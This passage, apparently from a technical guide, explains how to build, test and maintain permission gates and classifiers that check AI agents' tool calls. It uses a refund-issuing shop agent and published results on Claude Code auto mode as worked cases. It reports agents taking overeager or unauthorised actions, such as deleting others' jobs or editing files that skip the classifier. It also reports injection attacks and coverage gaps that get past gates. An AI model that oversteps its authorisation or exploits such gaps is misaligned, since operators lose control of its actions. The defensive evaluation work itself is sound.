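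Checks on single calls accounted for most of the improvement on both AgentDyn and DTap's telecom tasks, and running totals accounted for the rest. On AgentDyn, explicit limits on single calls cut the rate of successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding explicit totals cut it to 9.1%, tool lists to 5.9%, and limits based on past runs to 1.4%. The two cumulative controls, explicit totals and limits based on past runs, therefore contributed about 18 of the 52 percentage points. On DTap's telecom tasks they contributed 2.5 of 36, and the limits based on past runs added nothing. These shares might change if the controls were added in another order.

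On AgentDyn, the last step also lowered completion of harmless tasks from 70.0% to 63.3%, a difference of four tasks out of 60 that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison, raising the limits from the 80th percentile to the highest observed value changed the rate of successful attacks by at most 0.4 percentage points. Completion of harmless tasks on AgentDyn fell from 66.7% to 61.7%, but looser limits should increase completion, so differences of this size are probably noise.

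The quality of the past runs matters more. Building the policies from requests that a model had invented raised the rate of successful attacks by less than one percentage point on every test set, but it cut completion of harmless ASB tasks from 80.0% to 48.3%. An organization with few past runs could easily set limits that its ordinary work exceeds.

RATION may also help when nobody is attacking. In 12 web tasks where the requested page was missing, an undefended agent behaved unsafely in ten, mostly by probing other addresses, while an agent with RATION never did. Du and colleagues attribute this to cumulative limits, but they didn't test them separately from the tool lists and explicit constraints. Attackers who could tune their text against RATION raised the attack success rate on telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All of these successful attacks relied on a part of the agent's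 configuration that RATION assumes is trustworthy, and protecting that part cut the rate to 1.2%.

### History inside the score

*Agent Control Protocol* keeps a single score for each call and lets earlier calls raise it. Besides the history points for a recent denial or unusual frequency, its anomaly term adds points under three conditions:

| Condition | Points added |
|---|---|
| More than 10 matching calls in 60 seconds | 20 |
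| At least 3 matching calls in 5 minutes | 15 |
| The agent's denials in 24 hours reach a set number | 15 |

Calls match if they have the same agent, type of action and resource. Three denials within ten minutes also start a cooldown, during which the gate blocks every call from that agent, whatever the call's score. Approved calls in between don't reset the count.

The specification compares this with a version of the same engine that has no memory. A tester sent both versions 500 identical payment requests, each worth 35 points on its own. The version without memory approved all 500. The version with memory approved two, escalated eight, denied three and blocked the other 487 during the cooldown. The third request scored 35 + 15 = 50, enough for escalation, and the eleventh scored 35 + 15 + 20 = 70, enough for denial. (The 35 extra points exceed the maximum of 30 that the specification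 gives elsewhere for this term.)

This test shows that history can change a verdict, but not that it separates harmful calls from harmless ones. Nobody labelled the requests as harmful or harmless, and a legitimate batch of 500 payments would have got the same verdicts. All 500 requests also had the same timestamp, so none dropped out of the time windows and the cooldown never ended. In another test with the same kind of payment, the first denial came at the fourth request instead of the eleventh. The anomaly rules alone would give that fourth request 50 points, so it should have been escalated rather than denied. The shop should replay its own calls before relying on either test's figure.

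The second test included Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine that keeps no history. It approved ten payments in a row, but when the tester supplied a running count with each request, it denied further payments once the count reached the limit. So the shop can keep its existing engine if it adds a reliable counter. The gate has to check and update that counter in one step. Otherwise two refunds that arrive together can both be checked against the old total and both run.

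The shop also has to decide which calls share a counter. An earlier version of the protocol counted all of an agent's calls together, and 11 harmless reads raised the risk score of an unrelated payment from 50 to 70, which changed the decision from escalation to denial. The current version counts each combination of action and resource separately, so the payment stays at 50. But separate counters can miss a total that builds up across several kinds of call.

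Denials still count across the whole agent. In the demonstration with the planted transfer instructions, the legitimate $50 transfer was the third denial, so it locked the agent out of all its tools for five minutes. The specification reports a false-denial rate of zero in its separate tests, but that rate doesn't count approved calls that now have to wait for a person. At the shop, an agent-wide cooldown would mean that one suspicious conversation could block every other customer's refund. Applying the cooldown only to that conversation, with a higher denial limit for the whole agent, would do less damage.

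### Policies over the whole path

Some harm depends on the order of an agent's actions. Reading customer records and sending an email may each be fine, but an email sent after the agent has read the records could leak them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) therefore defines a policy as a function that takes the agent, its steps so far, the proposed action and a record shared by all the organization's agents, and returns the probability that the action violates the policy. In one example, an outgoing message gets a higher score if the agent has read more sensitive data earlier in the task.

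For the policies in the paper, the gate can update a few values before each call instead of rereading the whole path. These values include the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has approved, and the number of steps. Rules that involve several agents, such as one that keeps two departments' data apart, require the shared record.

If policy *j* returns the probability $\pi_j$, the chance that the action violates at least one policy is

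$$v = 1-\prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

This formula combines the scores from several policies on one action, not from several calls, and it assumes that the violations are independent. Suppose three policies each return 0.3 for a refund, which the formula combines into 0.66. If all three scores are based on the same three-day-old account, and such refunds violate either all three policies or none, the true chance of a violation is 0.3. If no refund ever violates more than one of the policies, the chance is 0.9. The shop would send a refund scored 0.3 to a reviewer but block one scored 0.66, so counting the same evidence three times would block a refund that should have been reviewed.

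The score also rises as an organization adds policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.01 give 0.18. Kaptein and colleagues write that the score doesn't grow artificially with the number of policies, but they later list as an open problem that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. They also admit that the scores in their company's software are uncalibrated severity ratings, so combining them doesn't produce a probability. An organization could group policies that use the same evidence, take the highest score in each group, multiply only across groups, and calibrate the result against outcomes.

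For the organization as a whole, the paper sets a constrained objective:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum u\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum v_T\Big] \le B$$

The sums run over all the agents' tasks. Here *u* is the value of a task, $v_T$ is the violation score at its last step, and *B* is the risk budget. Without the first part, a gate could meet any budget by blocking everything. The constraint doesn't require tasks to be independent, because expected values add up either way.

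Its weak point is that $v_T$ scores only the last step. If the agent finishes its 200 refunds by emailing a summary to the manager, $v_T$ is the score of that email, perhaps 0.001, even though there was a 33% chance that at least one of the refunds was harmful. The budget limits the risk of the session only if some policy carries the running total forward. The paper includes a policy whose score rises with the number of steps, but a step count isn't a probability of harm. The paper also reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well such a budget works.

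The gate can pass the action, steer the task or block the task. Steering pauses the task while the gate adds a warning to the agent's context, asks a person for approval or alerts someone. Blocking ends the whole task, which is harsher than the shop's BLOCK verdict. Steering is the better first response to a session that has merely run long.

### A session budget for refunds

The shop can combine a running budget with its existing scores. The gate adds up the scores of all refunds that run without approval during one night and returns REQUIRE APPROVAL if the next refund would take the total above 0.05. The budget can only make a verdict stricter.

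If the scores are calibrated and those of the unreviewed refunds add up to no more than 0.05, the chance that at least one of these refunds is harmful is at most 5%. This holds even if the risks are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each refund scores 0.002, 25 run without review and the 26th waits for review.

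Suppose a manufacturer recalls a coffee machine and 200 customers write in overnight, all entitled to refunds. The gate holds 175 of the refunds for review. Reviewing all 175 costs £525, including the cost of the few that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If the only reviewer has time for 40, the other 135 pass their deadline and the gate refuses them, which costs the shop another £6,750 in complaints and lost customers.

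On a bad night, when 40 of the 200 refunds are harmful, the budget cuts the shop's loss from £40,000 to about £9,000 if there are enough reviewers and they catch 90% of harmful refunds. In that case, the budget saves more than it costs if more than about one in 60 of the nights that reach the limit are bad. With a single reviewer, the threshold rises to about one in five.

If every night had 200 refunds, reaching the limit would not help the shop tell whether the night was bad, and if one night in 100 were bad, the shop would lose money by using the budget. The budget works better if bad nights are unusually busy. Du and colleagues found this pattern on AgentDyn, where attacked runs used more calls and tokens than harmless runs of the same requests. The shop should therefore set the limit above what its ordinary nights use, even if that means accepting more than a 5% chance of harm. Before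 a recall, a manager can raise the limit for refunds of the recalled product, up to its price, until a fixed date.

A second limit, on the amount refunded, protects against a faulty score. If the score wrongly stays near zero, the total of the scores hardly grows, however much money the agent refunds. The shop could require approval for every refund after the first £3,000 of a night. It should keep that total for the whole night as well as for each customer, because a total that restarts with every conversation doesn't limit what the agent pays out overnight.

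## Testing the gate and keeping it accurate

The session limits, the thresholds and the reviewer's catch rate are all estimates. The shop can check most of them before the new policy refuses a single customer:

1. Replay past calls against the proposed policy.
2. Run the policy on live calls without enforcing its verdicts.
3. Enforce it on part of the traffic.
4. Test again whenever the agent, the tools or the scorer changes.

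### Six measures

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | Harmful calls that ran ÷ all harmful calls |
| False-block rate | Harmless calls that the gate stopped ÷ all harmless calls |
| Approvals per hundred calls | 100 × calls held for a person ÷ all calls |
| Task completion | Tasks the agent finished correctly ÷ tasks it started |
| Delay | Time the gate adds to a call, as a median and a 99th percentile |
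| Coverage | Consequential calls that reached the check ÷ all consequential calls |

A call is consequential if it changes something or sends data somewhere.

Held calls complicate the first two measures. If the gate holds a harmful refund and the reviewer approves it, the money leaves, so the shop should count a miss for the approval step but not for the score. A harmless refund that expires because nobody answered within four hours is a false block. The shop should also report the time calls wait for a person separately, because a few long holds hardly change a median.

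Coverage is the easiest measure to forget, since the gate's log contains only the calls that reached the gate. The shop has to compare the log with a record from somewhere else. If the payment provider sent 1,000 refunds and the log contains 940 of them, coverage for refunds is 94%. When the shop measures both factors on harmful calls, coverage limits everything else:

$$\text{share of harmful calls stopped} = \text{coverage} \times \text{share stopped among those checked}$$

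### Replaying past calls

Stripe builds this step into Radar. Before a business adds or changes a rule, Stripe searches the business's past live payments for matches and groups them by outcome: disputed or with a fraud warning, refunded, blocked or failed, and succeeded. "Succeeded" means only that nobody has reported fraud or refunded the payment yet, so the shop should replay calls old enough for complaints to have arrived.

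For a proposed allow rule, Stripe also counts overrides, which are payments that Radar blocked but the new rule would let through. It advises against allow rules with many overrides. Allow rules are harder to evaluate than block rules because nobody knows which blocked payments would have turned out to be fraudulent.

The shop meets the same problem with the rule a manager proposed earlier, to allow refunds of up to £60 for parcels the courier has confirmed lost. Suppose 400 past refunds match it:

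| What happened under the old policy | Refunds |
|---|---|
| Ran, no problem so far | 310 |
| Ran, later turned out bad | 2 |
| Held and approved, no problem so far | 78 |
| Held and approved, later turned out bad | 1 |
| Held and rejected by the reviewer | 6 |
| Blocked because of the score | 3 |

The rule would save 85 reviews, worth £170. It would also release the nine refunds in the last two rows, whose outcomes are unknown, so the share of bad refunds under the new rule could be from 0.75% to 3%. If all nine were harmless, the shop would also avoid £450 in false blocks, for a total gain of £620. If one was harmful, it would lose £430 overall. Somebody should read those nine cases before the manager approves the rule.

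A replay works well for comparing single verdicts but predicts task completion poorly, because the recorded agent was responding to the old policy's verdicts. If the new policy had blocked the third call of a session, the agent might never have made the later calls in the recording.

Past traffic also contains few harmful calls. The shop needs about 220 of them to estimate a miss rate of about 17% to within five percentage points, and collecting that many takes six weeks even if it recognises every harmful refund. The shop can add test cases it knows are harmful and run them with the payment system disconnected. Stripe offers a similar way to check rules, using test card numbers that force a payment to a chosen risk level. The shop could have a dummy scorer return 0.001, 0.08, 0.5 and no score, and confirm that each produces the right verdict. This tests the code around the score but not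 the quality of the scorer.

### Running the policy without enforcing it

In a dry run, the new policy evaluates live calls and logs its verdicts while the old policy still decides whether they run. The shop can measure delay and approvals per hundred calls directly. A dry run of the cost-based thresholds would have shown 20 holds per hundred refunds, but the only reviewer can handle four.

Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes a gate that particularly needs a dry run. Google's system, in preview in November 2026, uses a language model to compare each proposed call with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. It blocks any call that fails either test. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns that the verdicts may vary because a language model produces them, and recommends reviewing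 them in a dry run before enforcing them. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* similarly recommends running access controls in audit mode and using the logs to report which calls they would have blocked before enforcing them.

Evaluating each test case once is not enough when the judge's verdicts vary. If the judge denies a certain harmless email one time in ten, a single evaluation will probably miss the problem, but 20 evaluations of the same email have an 88% chance of revealing it.

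The shop should read the calls that the policy would have blocked and a random sample of those it would have allowed, since any harmful calls it missed are among the allowed ones. If a reviewer checks *n* allowed calls and finds no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful calls could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 checked calls.

Google's system also shows why coverage needs checking at this stage. It doesn't evaluate model responses that arrive as a stream. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, an agent also needs a particular kind of identity and a gateway setting before anyone can apply a policy to it, and the operator has to redeploy an agent that lacks them. A dry-run report could look excellent because it leaves out half the company's agents. The remedy is to check the log against a full list of agents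 and tools.

### Enforcing on part of the traffic

The shop has to enforce the policy on some customers, perhaps a tenth, to learn how the agent responds to a refusal and whether customers leave while waiting for a refund, because a dry run can't show either. It should split the traffic by customer, not by call, so that a retry is subject to the same policy as the first attempt. Someone with several accounts could look for the group with the looser policy, so hard rules should apply to everyone from the start.

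Duplicate-order deletions are a sensible place to begin, since the shop can restore an order from a backup.

Task completion is the main measure to compare between the groups, and detecting small differences takes a lot of data. If the agent completes 90% of conversations under the old policy, reliably detecting a fall to 88% takes about 3,800 conversations in each group. Misses are too rare to compare this way, because a tenth of the traffic contains about one harmful refund every two days, so the shop still has to rely on its test cases for misses.

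### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, is an unusually well-documented gate. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives a fixed order in which the first matching step decides:

1. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules settle the calls that match them, with some exceptions.
2. Calls that only read, and most edits to files in the working folder, run without further checks.
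3. The classifier decides nearly everything else.

Because an early ALLOW is final in this rules-first design, auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as a rule for any shell command or any Python script. These rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules stay active, and Anthropic acknowledges that they can still let through destructive variants of permitted commands. An optional setting sends almost every shell command to the classifier, which increases coverage but delays each of those commands.

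Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a fast yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about the calls that the first one flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in those results can reach the classifier directly. This also means that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job number in a search or made it up.

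The classifier's own rules also have an order. A soft deny blocks an action unless an exception covers it or the user has asked for exactly that action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but "clean up the repo" is too vague to do so. A hard deny blocks the action whatever the user says, and by default it covers sending code or secrets outside the organization. But hard denies are sentences that a language model interprets, so they are weaker than the shop's hard rules, which compare values in code. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in centrally managed settings, which Claude Code checks before it calls the classifier.

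Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and users can't change these limits. If each harmless call had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three in a row would be blocked about once in 16 million attempts. A streak therefore nearly always has a common cause. According to Anthropic, the cause is usually that the classifier lacks information about the organization's systems.

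Claude Code's fallback has already changed for runs with nobody present to approve actions. In March, such a run ended when it reached either limit. Now Claude Code blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. A company that relied on the old behaviour to stop a hijacked agent overnight would have lost that protection in an update.

### Anthropic's March figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

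| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by employees, false blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions, misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out, misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" actions are meant to help the user but go beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also allows some calls that the first stage correctly flagged.

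The 0.4% false-block rate is per call, so a task with 100 checked calls has about a 33% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent. A false block matters less when the agent can find another way to do the job, as Anthropic says it usually does.

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be too low, because Anthropic used the same set to tune the first stage. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission, so a better estimate of risk would not have fixed those errors.

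### Rebuilding the stress test's rates

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each asked the agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The researchers varied how specific the request was, how many things it might cover and how much was at stake. Each request had a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to touch.

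The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each with the list, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. The counts give these rates:

| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, ran | Safe, blocked | Safe, ran | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 115/142 = 81.0% | 22/111 = 19.8% |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 64/91 = 70.3% | 22/69 = 31.9% |
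| 93 that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 51/51 = 100% | 0/42 = 0% |

The 93 actions in the last row were edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic exempts these because programmers can review them afterwards through version control, but in this test some of those files represented live jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited one of these files instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent wasn't trying to evade the gate.

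The classifier checked 91 of the 142 unsafe actions (64%) and stopped 30% of those, so auto mode stopped 19% overall. Even a perfect classifier would have missed the 36% it never checked. Incomplete coverage also makes the overall false-block rate look better, since the gate can't wrongly stop an edit it never checks.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same agent without a gate. It completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 42 under auto mode. With auto mode, the agent safely completed five more service-restart tasks and one fewer file-deletion task. Each task was run only once, so the net gain of four could be due to chance.

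Publishing the counts makes errors easier to spot. The paper gives a false-block rate of 29.5% for service restarts, which comes from dividing the 13 blocked safe actions by all 44 actions. Dividing by the 40 safe actions, as the paper does elsewhere, gives 32.5%. The agent also retried blocked restarts one at a time, so one disagreement with the classifier could be counted several times.

### Why the miss rates are 17% and 81%

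The two tests differ mainly in their cases. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set contains only actions that somebody noticed. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as the user's job and someone else's job with a similar name. Telling these targets apart often requires knowing who owns each one, and that information may be in the tool results, which the classifier doesn't receive.

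Coverage explains a smaller part of the misses. Excluding file edits lowers the miss rate only from 81.0% to 70.3%. How often agents edit files instead of running commands depends on the setting, and this test used simulated command-line tools that the agent sometimes failed to find, so the 36% may not be typical of ordinary programming.

The same gate could produce both sets of results. Suppose one in 100 of a company's harmless calls is like those in the stress test and the rest are like those of Anthropic's employees. The overall false-block rate would be 0.99 × 0.4% + 0.01 × 19.8%, or about 0.6%. Ji and colleagues say that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17% and shouldn't be applied to ordinary traffic. The shop should measure the rates for routine and ambiguous refunds separately, then weight them by how often each kind occurs.

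### Testing again after a change

The classifier ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in March, but requests that Claude Code sends to its own classifier now go to Sonnet 5 by default. The March and April error rates therefore describe an earlier gate. Auto mode can use different classifiers even within one month. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used auto mode as a comparison system but set its classifier model to gpt-5.6-luna, so the results apply to that combination.

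In August, Anthropic described a re-test by the safety company Apollo Research. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo repeated the test with attacks it had never shared. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

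On the unshared attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Comparing only overall miss rates would have hidden these new misses. The shop should compare its old and new versions case by case, since the newly missed calls could include the kind that does it the most harm. It should also measure false blocks. Anthropic doesn't give a false-block rate for the hardened version, so the improvement may have come with more false blocks, which the 7% doesn't measure.

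A re-test also needs attacks that work when the gate is off. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without the gate, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. That is good evidence that the models themselves resist these attacks, but it left the gate almost nothing to prevent, so the test is weak evidence about the gate.

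The shop can keep a fixed set of a few hundred past calls and known attacks and replay it after every change to the model, prompt, tools, scorer or rules. A new tool also needs its own row in the table of permitted calls. An agent that gains a `send_voucher` tool can give money away without calling `issue_refund`, so none of the refund limits would apply.

### Signs of drift

A gate can become less accurate even if the shop changes nothing, because customers, attackers and reviewers change.

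A rising approval rate is one sign that reviewers have become less careful. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March and 97% in August. To test its own reviewers, the shop can plant known bad refunds that the payment system will never pay. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 has a true catch rate between 79% and 96%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious decline. If the catch rate has dropped, the shop should recompute both thresholds. If the reviewers are as good as before, the held calls have probably become safer, and the shop should recalibrate the score so that fewer harmless refunds are held for review.

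Another sign is scores bunching just below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.003, and 55% of refunds scored between 0.002 and 0.004 normally fall below it. This month, 260 out of 400 do, instead of the expected 220. That difference is four standard deviations, too large to be chance. If the change began with a new version of the scorer, the shop should recalibrate it and set the thresholds again. If it comes from a cluster of new accounts, somebody may have learned which details lower the score. The shop should then send a random tenth of the refunds just below the threshold to a reviewer, so that no score guarantees skipping review, and use the findings to improve the scorer. Lowering the threshold instead would help only until those customers adjusted. The same check works for amounts that bunch just under the £500 limit.

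Exception lists also tend to grow. Among active command-line users of Claude Code, the share who had written their own allow rule for shell commands rose by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each exception at the shop should have an owner and an expiry date. Before renewing an exception, the owner can replay the calls it decided with the exception removed. If no verdicts change, the shop can delete it. If several exceptions concern the same warehouse or courier, the policy is probably missing a fact about it. When auto mode repeatedly blocks one destination, Anthropic recommends adding that destination to the list of trusted systems. The entry permits sending data there but not deleting anything, so it is narrower than an allow rule for the whole command.

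Coverage can also fall while every other measure looks normal, for example when a developer connects the agent to a second payment provider. The shop should repeat its comparison of the gate's log with the providers' records every month. If it finds a refund the gate never checked, it should withdraw the agent's access to the provider that issued the refund until the agent's calls to that provider pass through the enforcement point.
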